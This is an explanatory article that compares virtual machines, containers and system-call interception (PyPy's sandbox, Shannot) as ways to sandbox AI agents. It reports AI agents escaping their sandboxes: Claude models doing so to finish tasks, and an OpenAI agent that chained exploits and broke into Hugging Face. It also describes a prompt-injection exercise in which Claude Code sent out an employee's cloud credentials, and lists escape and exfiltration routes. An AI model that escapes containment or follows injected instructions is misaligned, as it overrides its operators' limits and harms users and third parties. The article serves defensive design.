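# Sandboxing AI agents with virtual machines or with system-call interception

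## System calls, kernels and the places where a sandbox can be put

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service. A sandbox is an environment that limits what those actions can reach. Engineers used sandboxes for web pages and phone apps long before AI agents existed, and two of their designs are now alternatives for sandboxing agents. One gives the agent a separate computer, usually a simulated one, and allows almost anything inside it. The other runs the agent's code under a trusted program that intercepts every request to the outside and decides how to respond.

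*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a new sandbox for Apple computers, reports a survey of 68 users of AI coding agents, fewer than 40% of whom ran their agents in a sandbox. The figure is rough because the respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and a university course, and Prasakis treats their answers as anecdotal.

### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own only writes text. A program called the harness turns that text into actions. It builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, stores the conversation and controls which actions can run without a person's consent (Joshi, 2026). *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the source for this description, is a catalogue of design decisions drawn largely from Joshi's own product.

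*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` (which lists the files in a folder) and report the output. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

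The model never acts on the computer directly. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), which describes how OpenAI runs commands for its models, says that the model "only proposes a tool call". An ordinary program must carry out that call, so a limit on the program holds whatever the model writes.

Tools vary greatly in how much they let a model do. A weather tool takes the name of a city and returns a forecast. A shell tool takes any command line, so the model can use it to start any program on the machine, such as the Go and Java programs and the running web server that Xu and colleagues mention. One short command to install a software package can download hundreds of files and run scripts that came with them. The harness receives only that line of text, but the computer carries out thousands of operations to run it. Anyone checking what an agent does therefore has to choose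 a level at which to check, and the tool call is only the highest.

### What the kernel does, and the path of one file write

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. Programs run above it as processes, each with its own memory that other processes cannot normally read. A process can add numbers and sort lists by itself, but to open a file, start another program or reach the network, it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel, and states that programs generally make system calls through small wrapper functions in a library rather than directly.

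Few of a program's effects bypass system calls. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like system passes through the single call `read`. Their exception is memory mapping, in which a program has the kernel map a file into its memory and then reads it like any other memory. Setting up the mapping also takes a system call, so a sandbox can intervene there, but it won't see the individual reads that follow.

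One small operation makes the designs comparable. A Python program opens a configuration file, `/srv/shop/server.conf`, and adds the line `timeout = 60`. On a Linux machine without any sandbox, this happens:

1. The model's reply contains the program. The harness starts a Python interpreter as a new process and hands it the text. An interpreter is a program that reads code and carries it out statement by statement.
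2. The interpreter reaches the statement that opens the file and calls the library's wrapper function. The wrapper puts the number of the system call and its arguments, among them the file's path, where the kernel expects them, and executes a processor instruction that passes control to the kernel.
3. The kernel looks up the path, compares the file's permissions with the rights of the account under which the process runs, and returns a small number that stands for the open file.
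4. When the program closes the file, the interpreter makes a second system call, `write`, with that number and the new text. The kernel copies the text into its own memory and returns the count of bytes it took.
5. A little later the kernel puts the text on the disk. The Python process may be long gone by then.

The change is a side effect, which is any change that outlasts the code that made it. Restarting a service and sending a message also have side effects.

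The only check is in step 3, and it is based on the account a program runs under. In the simplest setup, the harness and everything it starts run under the user's own account, so the kernel treats a command that the model invented exactly like one that the user typed.

### Where a boundary can go

Every sandbox changes something along this path. Prasakis sorts the designs by whether the boundary lies in a kernel that the sandbox shares with the rest of the machine, in a programming language's runtime, or around a separate kernel.

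A container is a group of processes that share the real machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the system. The traced write still goes to that kernel, which looks up `/srv/shop/server.conf` in the container's own set of files.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Special processor features and a monitor program isolate it from the real computer. The real computer and its operating system are called the host, and the system inside the VM is called the guest. All five steps take place in the guest, and the text normally ends up on a simulated disk. If the file is in a host folder that the user has shared with the guest, the write changes a real file on the host.

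System-call interception puts the boundary between steps 2 and 3. A trusted program, the controller, receives the call before it takes effect and can allow it, refuse it, change it or imitate its result. Google's gVisor works roughly like this for ordinary programs. The strictest variant moves the boundary up into the interpreter. A restricted interpreter, such as the sandboxed version of the Python implementation PyPy, cannot reach the operating system. Its `open` sends a message to the controller, which controls whether any file changes.

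Each of these boundaries holds only if the code that enforces it has no exploitable faults. Engineers call this trusted code, and for a container it includes the whole host kernel.

### Which side the harness is on

The boundary around the code that an agent runs often encloses the harness too, but it doesn't have to. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic describes harnesses that share a container with the files they work on. The model's code then runs beside the user's passwords and access keys, and if the container fails, the session is lost. OpenAI also recommends separating the harness from the code in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, which describes its toolkit for building agents, because this helps keep credentials out of the place where model-written code executes.

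Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* recounts that Cowork at first ran entirely inside a VM on the user's computer, including the agent loop, so any failure during VM startup made the product unusable. The engineers then moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the VM. They judge the loss of security minimal because the VM still controls the files and network that the code can reach. That seems right for the code, but the loop, which handles text from an untrusted model, now runs on the host without the VM around it.

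It is easy to overlook that a sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user attaches through MCP, a common protocol for connecting outside tools to a model, must enforce their own limits. The per-command sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar gap, and Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* advises users who want built-in tools and MCP servers behind the same boundary to run the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox. In the harness that Joshi describes, commands run as separate processes under a sandbox profile, while the harness's own file tools run inside its engine. If the model edits `server.conf` with one of these file tools instead of a Python program, the harness makes the system calls itself, and a sandbox around the shell does not restrict them.

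### Mistakes, injected instructions and attacks

What a sandbox has to withstand depends on how the harmful action came about.

An agent can do damage by mistake, even if no one has tampered with its instructions. It may misread the task and delete the wrong folder, or install a package whose name it made up and which a criminal has since registered. Better models make fewer plain errors, but Anthropic reports that they are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

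Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine setup work and included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction had come through the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect.

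The hardest case is code written to attack the sandbox itself, by exploiting a fault in the kernel, the monitor program or the controller. An outsider may have planted it, or the agent may have written it. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that found and used a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox and onto the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Prasakis concludes that the cause does not matter, and designs for a hostile agent with full rights inside the sandbox. This is a prudent rule for builders, but it is too coarse for comparing designs because the three threats call for different defenses. A container that a skilled attacker could escape will still stop nearly every mistaken deletion outside it. Even a VM with no possible escape does not prevent an injected agent from sending away a file it was supposed to read.

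### The host boundary and the network boundary

That last case involves the network boundary, which separates the sandbox from machines other than its host. The host boundary separates the sandbox from the machine it runs on and protects that machine's files and programs. Prasakis says the network boundary should keep data inside the sandbox from leaking and protect strangers from an agent that uses the sandbox as a base for attacks. Traffic from the sandbox to other machines is called egress.

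Neither the host boundary nor the network boundary makes up for the lack of the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, explains why. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out the user's login keys for other computers, and one with unrestricted file access can tamper with files to escape the sandbox and gain network access. The traced write concerns only the host boundary. If `server.conf` also holds a database password and the program posts the file to a website, the network boundary has to stop it, regardless of how many kernels are involved.

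Blocking all network access would solve this problem, but it would also prevent much ordinary work. Xu and colleagues point out that agents use the network to fetch live data, call web services and install packages. They therefore route all outbound requests from their hosted containers through a filter that allows only addresses the developer has approved.

### Three tasks

How much a sandbox may forbid depends on the job. Three jobs will serve as test cases.

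| Task | What the agent has to reach | What should remain afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Upgrade a library in a code repository and make the tests pass | The repository, a package server, compilers and whatever programs the tests start | Edited files, for a person to review |
| B. Find out why a web server on a live machine fails, and repair its configuration | Logs, running processes and settings of that particular machine | A changed file and a restarted service on the real machine |
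| C. Combine the results of a few API calls into a summary | Two or three known web services (an API is an interface through which programs query such a service) | A piece of text |

Task A is the standard work of coding agents. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use a similar task as the running example in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, their review of agent software: an agent adds a feature to a large repository, runs the tests and submits the change. They describe sandboxing as a way to contain unintended side effects, which suits task A because the agent can work on a copy of the repository until someone accepts the result. It suits task B less well because the side effects are the purpose of the job, and even a perfect repair to a copy of the server would leave the shop offline. Task C needs only a few lines of Python and permission to contact the right addresses, and it can be done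 without the traced file write.

### Confine the place, or judge the request

A designer can isolate the environment where the code runs and leave what happens inside it unrestricted, or check each request the code makes and decide whether to grant it.

Experience with human judges favours setting a fixed boundary over judging each action. Claude Code originally asked its user before every change or command, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. After the company gave the agent a fixed area in which to work freely, the number of prompts fell by 84%. Both figures are Anthropic's own. The 93% approval rate is evidence against asking users, but it is little evidence against system-call interception, because a controller is a program that doesn't tire and can check the ten-thousandth call as carefully as the first.

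The argument for judging requests starts from the moment a model's output becomes a real action. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say unsafe decisions should remain open to checking, delay or refusal until that moment, because side effects follow it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness that resists prompt injection, puts the check in the harness because the harness performs the effects. The harness would test each call against permissions stored outside the conversation, where injected text cannot alter them. A boundary around the agent's environment is coarser, because it lets the agent destroy a file inside as freely as repair it.

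But a system call carries little information for deciding whether to allow it. In task B, where the agent works on the live server, an operator who intercepts system calls must write a rule that allows `timeout = 60` but blocks a line that would take the shop offline. Both reach the kernel as the same call to `write`, on the same file, with different bytes. An operator who uses a virtual machine must instead decide beforehand whether to put the server's real files inside it.

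## The case for virtual machines and containers

Supporters of virtual machines point out that a coding agent clones repositories, builds programs in several languages and runs web servers to test them. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* concludes that such an agent will often need "a full computer". Cloudflare, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), the container company Docker and the hosting company Fly.io all offer one. If the agent wrecks the machine, the machine's owner can discard it or roll it back.

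In Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*, Fly.io's chief executive, Kurt Mackey, calls Claude a "hyperproductive five-year-old savant". He says it tries everything, including things that work, so it should have a computer where doing so does no harm. Fly.io and the other companies sell such computers, so they have a commercial interest in their claims about speed and safety.

### The file write in a virtual machine

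Modern processors have features, such as Intel's VT-x, that let a guest kernel run directly on the chip while the host stays in control. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM uses these features, and the virtual machine monitor runs on top of it as an ordinary program.

The processor keeps the guest separate from the host in two ways. It translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that only the host can edit, so the guest has no address for the host's private memory. It also halts the guest and passes control to KVM, an event called an exit, whenever the guest touches something the host has reserved, such as the address of a simulated device. Between exits, the guest's instructions run on the processor at nearly full speed.

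Suppose the Python program that edits `server.conf` runs in such a machine:

1. The guest kernel receives the program's system calls and handles them as the kernel of an unsandboxed machine would, using the guest's own files, permissions and memory. The host normally plays no part in this.
2. Some time later the guest kernel moves the text to its disk. It works out which numbered blocks of the disk hold the file, and its disk driver places a request in a queue in guest memory: write these bytes at this position.
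3. The driver signals the simulated disk by writing to a reserved address. This causes an exit, and KVM notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor reads the request from the queue, checks it, and makes a system call to the host kernel to write the bytes into a disk image, which is one large file on the host that holds the guest's whole disk.
5. The host kernel writes to the image, and the monitor signals to the guest that the disk has finished.

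When an agent in a virtual machine edits `/srv/shop/server.conf`, the host kernel eventually receives a system call, but that call contains only a position in the disk image file and the bytes to write. The path exists only inside the guest. Deleting the image deletes the edit, along with everything else the agent did to that disk.

The processor does not check disk requests, so the safety of step 4 depends on the monitor. An agent with full rights in the guest can replace the guest kernel and fill the queue with any requests. If the monitor accepted a position beyond the end of the disk, or a memory address outside the guest, the guest might read or overwrite the monitor's memory. Any input the guest sends to a simulated device could be hostile, and each extra device adds code that must handle such input correctly.

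### Firecracker

AWS wrote the best-known small monitor, Firecracker, for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) fault the usual monitor, QEMU, for its size and complexity. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code, simulates over 40 devices and can need up to 270 different system calls. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and is written in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. A stripped-down VM of this kind is called a microVM.

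Firecracker simulates a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of an old keyboard controller. It leaves out USB, graphics and sound, and it cannot start Windows. The code for the disk takes around 1,400 lines, and the code for the keyboard controller takes fewer than 50. Agache and colleagues also chose not to let the guest open files in host folders, because file systems are large and complicated. A guest that can only read and write numbered blocks never reaches most of the file system code in the host kernel.

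Firecracker is a small monitor, but KVM adds about 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory and disk access. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted code. They chose to use Linux's components because these had been heavily used for years and AWS's staff knew how to run them.

AWS also planned for a fault in the monitor. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process. It gives the process access to almost no files, hides other processes and networks from it, removes its administrative rights, and installs a filter that allows only 24 system calls and 30 specific device-control requests. An attacker who took over the monitor would still have to get past these restrictions. The leading example of virtualization therefore uses system-call filtering as a second layer of defense.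 The filter can be this strict because AWS wrote the one program it applies to and knows which calls that program makes. Nobody can know this in advance for the programs a coding agent will start.

The reported overhead is low. According to Agache and colleagues, a Firecracker VM starts the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and one host can create up to 150 VMs a second. The Firecracker project's website still gives the same figures. In the paper's tests, Firecracker's monitor used about 3 MB per VM, compared with 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU.

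The start-up tests used a bare Linux kernel with almost no drivers and no network card. Adding the card lengthened start-up by about 20 milliseconds, and using the standard Ubuntu kernel of the time lengthened it by 900. A coding agent that needs an ordinary Linux system will therefore take longer to start than the headline time, unless the provider starts it from a saved snapshot. Disk access was also slow in 2020, when the guest managed around 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this, and found the speed adequate for Lambda.

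### The same write in a container

A container has no guest kernel, no simulated disk and no monitor, so the write goes straight to the host kernel. The kernel looks up `/srv/shop/server.conf` starting from the container's root folder, which is usually a folder that the container software keeps on the host's disk.

The separation comes from features of that same kernel:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own set of names. Process number 1, the user "root" and the network card `eth0` can each mean something different inside the container and outside it. The container's separate view of the files works the same way.
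- Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and other resources the group can use. They stop a runaway test from starving the host but have no bearing on which file it writes.
- A system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp-bpf, checks the number and arguments of each call before the kernel acts on it, and can refuse the call.

Docker turns on such a filter by default. It also applies access rules from a Linux security module and withholds some of root's powers, since a process that could load kernel modules or create device files could easily escape the container. Fly.io's 2020 essay *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* counts these defaults as a success, mainly because developers leave them on. Before that, security specialists had mocked Docker's isolation for almost a decade.

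The traced write passes the filter, as it should, because hardly any program can work without opening and writing files. It is harder to decide which other calls to allow. Linux has almost 400 system calls. A trivial program needs 15 of them, but Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, as well as 52 kinds of device-control request. A filter loose enough for a general-purpose computer leaves much of the kernel exposed, and a tighter one breaks programs.

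No filter can protect against a flaw in a call that every program needs. The Fly.io essay gives the example of `waitid`, a harmless-looking call for waiting on another process. A missing check in `waitid` once let programs overwrite kernel memory.

### Why containers rank lower, and who uses them anyway

AWS's history shows that its engineers trust VMs more than containers to isolate code. The first version of Lambda used containers, which share a kernel, to separate a single customer's functions, but it used VMs to separate customers from one another. From 2018, the engineers moved Lambda to Firecracker, giving each slot in which a function runs its own VM. AWS applied the same reasoning to AI-written code in its June 2026 announcement, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*. It acknowledged that containers start in seconds but argued that their shared kernel needs "significant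 custom hardening" before they can safely hold untrusted code.

Docker, a company best known for containers, has a different objection. Its *Why MicroVMs* (2026), by a product marketing manager and a software engineer, points out that coding agents routinely build and start containers themselves. They do this through the Docker daemon, a background program that needs wide powers over the kernel. An operator who keeps the agent in a container can give that container elevated privileges or connect it to the host's daemon, but either choice weakens the container's isolation. In a microVM, the agent gets a private daemon with wide powers over the guest kernel only.

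This seems a stronger argument than the general warning about kernel flaws, because it doesn't depend on how often such flaws turn up, but it applies only to agents that need to run containers. Task A, the library upgrade, meets that condition if its tests start a database in a container.

*Why MicroVMs* also rejects two other options. General-purpose VMs start slowly and use a lot of memory, so developers skip them. Language-level sandboxes such as V8 isolates, which run many small JavaScript programs inside one process, start fast, but an agent inside one can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands.

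Even supporters of VMs recommend containers for some workloads. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an essay by one of the community experts Docker calls Captains, bases the level of isolation on how far the operator trusts the code. It recommends an ordinary container for code that a team has written, reviewed and tested, and a container with stricter filters for automated builds that pull in outside packages or for an agent whose every step a developer reviews. Under this scheme, only an agent that works unsupervised needs a microVM. The Fly.io essay is less strict. Its author would tune a lightweight process jail first if time was short and the code wasn't hostile, and thinks restricting the network is usually a better use of effort.

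Some companies run unsupervised agents in containers at scale. Cloudflare's sandboxes use its container service, which the design company Figma uses to run code from agents and users. In a comparison of cloud providers, InfoQ (2026) lists Cloudflare's containers alongside Google's gVisor (which intercepts system calls), Microsoft's Hyper-V microVMs and Amazon's Firecracker. It judges a microVM's boundary materially stronger than a container's, but that judgement is about hostile code and matters less for an agent's mistakes.

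### No list to foresee

The main attraction of a VM is that its owner doesn't have to predict which operations the agent will need. In task A, a package may come with an install script that calls a compiler, which looks for system libraries, and the tests may open local network ports and start helper programs. The agent often finds out about these steps only when one fails. A filter requires someone to decide about each kind of operation beforehand, whereas a VM's guest kernel can offer all of Linux. As Agache and colleagues argue, this leaves the threat model unchanged because they already treat the guest kernel as untrusted.

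*The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* describes a running Docker sandbox in which the agent worked as root, with full control of the VM. Its author first thought this had to be a mistake. He came to think it right, because the agent legitimately needs to install packages and build containers. Limiting it inside the VM would solve the wrong problem, he argues, since the boundary "constrains where the consequences land."

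Experience mostly supports the claim that ordinary software runs unchanged. In a service that runs code from hundreds of thousands of customers, Agache and colleagues found that the only software that failed in a Firecracker VM was software that needed particular hardware. The Docker essay reports a small exception on an Apple laptop, where a component of the author's website assumed 4-kilobyte memory pages but the sandbox's VM used 16-kilobyte ones. The build produced all 354 pages of the site and then reported failure, and the author spent half an hour finding out why. The same build took 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox and 1 minute 45 seconds on the host. He attributes the difference to chance, and one pair of runs can show only that the VM's overhead was small for this job.

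Someone setting up a VM still has to list which folders the agent gets, which network addresses it can contact and which accounts it can use. The owner of a project can usually name these. System-call interception requires a list of kernel operations, which few developers could write for their own test suite.

### Agents in virtual machines in 2026

Docker Sandboxes, which appeared in April 2026, put each agent session in its own microVM on the developer's computer. Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, but developers also use Macs and Windows machines, so Docker wrote a new monitor that uses the virtualization features built into each of the three systems. Docker claims that the result has "no tradeoff" in speed or compatibility, but *Why MicroVMs* gives no start-up time. In the later, more careful essay, the Docker Captain says the sandboxes start in seconds, warns readers not to assume they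 match Firecracker's 125 milliseconds, and admits that start-up overhead adds up for anyone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute. In September Docker added a hosted version with the same commands as the local one, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

A developer can build something similar from free software. Fedora Magazine published a setup for Claude Code that starts each container as a microVM with its own kernel, and reported startup times of hundreds of milliseconds. The author, who doesn't sell a sandbox, calls a microVM "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full VM, or even one in the cloud, for software that might be dangerous.

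The hosted services differ in how disposable they consider the computer to be. Docker advises users to delete the sandbox and start again when an agent goes astray. Fly.io's Sprites, Firecracker-based VMs launched in January 2026, are built to persist. Mackey thinks short-lived sandboxes suit coding agents badly because the agent must rebuild its tools every time it returns to a piece of work. A Sprite shuts down when idle but keeps its disk, and its user can restore an earlier checkpoint. He says it comes online in one to twelve seconds, which is much slower than a bare Firecracker VM but probably faster than reinstalling a project's dependencies.

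AWS's Lambda MicroVMs fall between the two. A customer supplies the files and build instructions, AWS starts the program once and saves a snapshot, and each new VM resumes from that snapshot. A session can last up to eight hours and use up to 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and AWS can suspend it while the user is away. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while tool calls run in a MicroVM the customer controls, so the harness stays outside the VM.

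Large companies often run containers with Kubernetes, a system that spreads them over many machines in small groups called pods. Google has introduced an extension, Agent Sandbox, that creates and deletes isolated environments for agents. Google Cloud calls kernel-level isolation "non-negotiable" for agents that execute code. The Stack reports that Agent Sandbox can use either Kata Containers, which puts each pod in a VM, or gVisor. Two companies that run agents in Agent Sandbox can therefore rely on different trusted code. Red Hat offers a preview version based on Kata, while the example AWS Labs publishes for EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, uses gVisor.

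Kata has been hard to run efficiently in the cloud because a rented cloud server is normally a VM already, and a VM inside a VM runs slowly. In 2020 the Fly.io essay called this the big problem with microVMs, since running them efficiently required renting entire physical machines. The Stack reports the same requirement for Kata on EKS.

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to Cross (2026) in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*. In its announcement, AWS calls them a building block that gives each container, pod or task "the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine". Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* that a sandbox takes processor time and memory from the customer's rented server but runs beside that server instead of inside it. Nitro, the hypervisor that divides AWS's physical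 machines into ordinary virtual servers, separates the two directly. A customer switches the feature on with one line in a pod's description and pays nothing beyond the usual charges.

Nitro Sandboxes have two modes. Isolated mode protects the host and its neighbours from the sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the people who administer the host. A separate service can hold back decryption keys until the hypervisor has proved which code is running. Confidential mode helps a company that doesn't trust its cloud administrators with an agent's data, but it adds no protection against the agent itself.

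Vaughan-Nichols says readers can trust the new product because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record is evidence for the hypervisor, but weaker evidence for the new parts that create and manage sandboxes. The claim of near-native speed comes from AWS. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the limits in AWS's documentation. A sandbox can't use a graphics processor directly, a server can hold at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and customers get half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads at once. The last limit is probably for security. Agache and colleagues switched off this sharing of cores in Lambda because one program on a core can sometimes infer another's data from its timing.

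### What a wall leaves undecided

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) points out that isolation doesn't control how an agent uses the tools inside its sandbox. The article describes a sandbox, released by AWS in October 2026, that checks an agent's actions against a set of rules. One rule might let the agent publish code only after the tests have passed. A VM has no place to put such a rule. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's explanation of the design, also co-wrote the Firecracker paper, so at least one leading supporter of microVMs doesn't consider them enough on their own.

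Users also make deliberate gaps in the isolation. Firecracker keeps host folders away from the guest for safety, but a coding agent on a laptop is of little use unless its edits reach the developer. Docker Sandboxes therefore share the project folder with the host, at the same path, and the Fedora setup mounts it too. The agent could write a Git hook there, a small script that runs on the host with the developer's rights the next time the developer commits code.

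The network is another such opening. Docker's filter works by domain, so an agent with permission to fetch code from github.com could also post a password file there. Cross notes that Nitro Sandboxes don't stop unauthorised outbound calls, so customers have to block them with separate network rules.

Task B, the repair of a live web server, is the most extreme case. If the agent works in a fresh VM, its owner must give it a login to the real server. Every command that matters then goes through this approved connection and takes effect on a machine outside the sandbox. The VM still protects the computer it runs on, but it doesn't protect the shop's server.

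## The case for a restricted interpreter

Supporters of a restricted interpreter would have the agent repair the shop's live server without a login to it. The agent's code can calculate, loop and process text freely, but to open a file or start a program it has to send a request to the controller, which can answer at once or hold the request until a person has looked at it. Supporters argue that it is safe to let the code make any request, because nothing happens until the controller answers.

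PyPy, an alternative to CPython (the standard implementation of Python), has included a restricted interpreter for more than a decade. PyPy developer Armin Rigo stresses in *A second life for the Sandbox* that it can run a whole untrusted program written in ordinary Python, with no forbidden syntax. He calls the approach lighter than a full virtual machine and much more flexible than Linux's seccomp filter. It also needs no support from the operating system.

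### How PyPy's sandbox handles a request

PyPy's developers write the interpreter in RPython, a restricted form of Python that a tool translates into C. In the sandboxed version, the tool also replaces every call to an outside function, such as the C library's function for opening a file, with a stub. The stub writes the operation's name and arguments to a pipe (a channel between two processes) and waits for the reply. PyPy's developers describe an attacker as "stuck within a C program" whose only external calls write to one pipe and read from another. These reads and writes are themselves system calls, but they reach only the controller.

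With this interpreter, the edit to `server.conf` goes as follows:

1. The controller, an ordinary Python program, starts the sandboxed PyPy as a separate process and holds the other ends of its pipes.
2. The agent's program opens `/srv/shop/server.conf`. Where the interpreter would normally call the C library, the stub writes `os_open` and its arguments, among them the path, to the pipe. The process then waits.
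3. The controller looks up the path in a directory tree of its own making. The entry there may stand for the real file, for a copy in the controller's memory or for a text that never existed on any disk. The controller stores the entry under an unused number, say 5, and sends 5 back. The kernel knows nothing about this number.
4. The program closes the file, and another stub sends the number 5 with the text `timeout = 60`. The controller finds the entry for 5 and decides what to do with the text.
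5. The controller replies with a count of bytes, and the program continues. Nothing in the reply reveals whether a real file changed.

When a program writes to a file, PyPy's controller, unlike a virtual machine's host, receives the file's path along with the text. The real file doesn't change until the controller acts.

PyPy comes with a demonstration controller that presents a small virtual tree of read-only folders containing Python's library and reports that the running program is `/bin/pypy-c`. To run a script, the user puts it in a folder that the controller presents as `/tmp`, which is also read-only. This controller would therefore refuse the edit to `server.conf`. The user can also cap the program's memory and running time.

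Not much of this depends on Python. Any interpreter written in RPython can get the same stubs, and PyPy's developers report that they tried this successfully with a JavaScript interpreter.

### Why PyPy's developers don't filter the language

A program running in a normal Python interpreter can get around a ban on dangerous features such as `import` and `open`. It can take any object, even an empty list, and look up its class, then the class from which all others descend, then every class that the interpreter has loaded. Some of those classes can open files or start programs. A language filter has to block every such route, and one oversight is enough for an escape.

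PyPy's documentation refers readers to pysandbox, a project of this kind that its developer, Victor Stinner, abandoned in 2013 as broken by design. Python's own developers had already removed two similar modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, from the standard library. The Python developer Nick Coghlan (2014) explains in *Reviving restricted mode?* that they did so because they judged sandboxing to be hard enough at the operating system level and harder still inside a process.

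In PyPy's design, a program may well find a hidden function that opens files, but this doesn't help the attacker. The function ends in a stub like every other, so its request still goes to the controller.

PyPy's developers also considered keeping CPython and linking it to a special C library that forwards each call. They rejected this because CPython has many obscure faults that make it access memory wrongly and crash. A skilled attacker can often use such a crash to take control of the process and then make system calls without going through the library. PyPy's developers say the C code their tool generates has no such faults "as long as our code generators are correct". The generators are less code to trust than all of CPython, and the sandboxed build adds run-time checks, for example against writing past the end of an array.

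PyPy's design depends heavily on that condition. AWS put a system-call filter around Firecracker in case the monitor had a fault, but PyPy's design has no second barrier of its own. If an attacker took control of the PyPy process, the kernel would treat it like any other program the user had started.

### The 2019 redesign

PyPy's core developers had neglected the sandbox. Rigo blames a lack of interest from users and the effort of keeping it up to date. Then Anvil, a British company that still ran the last PyPy version with a working sandbox, paid for a month of work to modernise it.

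Gonzalez (2019), in *Sandbox 2*, quotes Rigo's announcement of the result and adds that it reminds him of gVisor. Rigo compares the new protocol to the way a process communicates with a kernel. In the old design, the stub packed up the text to be written, but in the new one it sends only the raw arguments of the call. For the edit to `server.conf`, it reports a call to `write` with the file number 5, the memory address where the text begins and the length 13 (twelve characters and a line break). If the controller supports `write`, it requests those 13 bytes from the sandboxed process's memory. For a `read`, the controller puts the file's content into that memory at the address the program gave.

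The sandboxed interpreter can forward every call to the controller without code specific to that call, so a developer who wants to support another call changes only the controller. Rigo hoped this would make the sandbox easier to maintain, but he acknowledges that it also puts more responsibility on the controller, which must now interpret every argument. A hostile program can send any address and any length, so a controller that doesn't check them might try to fetch a billion bytes.

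Rigo called this version early but probably usable. It did not limit memory or processor time, and he suggested standard tools such as `ulimit` for that. PyPy's documentation still describes the first design, with a warning that it is old and unmaintained and that a new version is in progress in separate branches of the code. The newest of those branches implements Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021.

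In March 2026, a PyPy maintainer wanted Claude Code to repair failing tests in PyPy but worried about "letting an AI agent loose" on his development machine. According to the project's blog, PyPy (2026), he confined it with bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that starts a process with a restricted view of the system, rather than with PyPy's own sandbox. That sandbox didn't suit the job, because Claude Code isn't a Python script and repairing an interpreter means running compilers and test programs. His choice is therefore not an argument against using PyPy's sandbox for other jobs.

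### Shannot, a controller for agents that repair servers

Shannot, a free program, uses the redesigned PyPy sandbox for jobs like task B. The agent writes a whole Python script instead of typing commands one by one. The command `shannot run` executes the script in the sandbox and records what it tries to do, and `shannot approve` shows the record to a person. The changes reach the machine, which can be a remote server, only after the person approves them.

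Suppose the script reads the web server's log, adds `timeout = 60` to `server.conf` and restarts the service. Shannot's controller treats each kind of request differently:

- For reads, it presents a virtual file system that contains only the paths the operator has exposed.
- It captures each write with its full content. The reviewer sees the old and new versions of `server.conf` side by side, and the real file changes only after approval.
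- It compares each command with an approval profile, a settings file with one list of commands to approve automatically and another of commands to refuse. The sample profile approves `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `systemctl status`, among others, and refuses patterns such as `rm -rf /`. All other commands, including the restart, wait in a queue, so a script that needs the result of a queued command can't have it yet.
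- It refuses all network connections, because the sandbox has no sockets.

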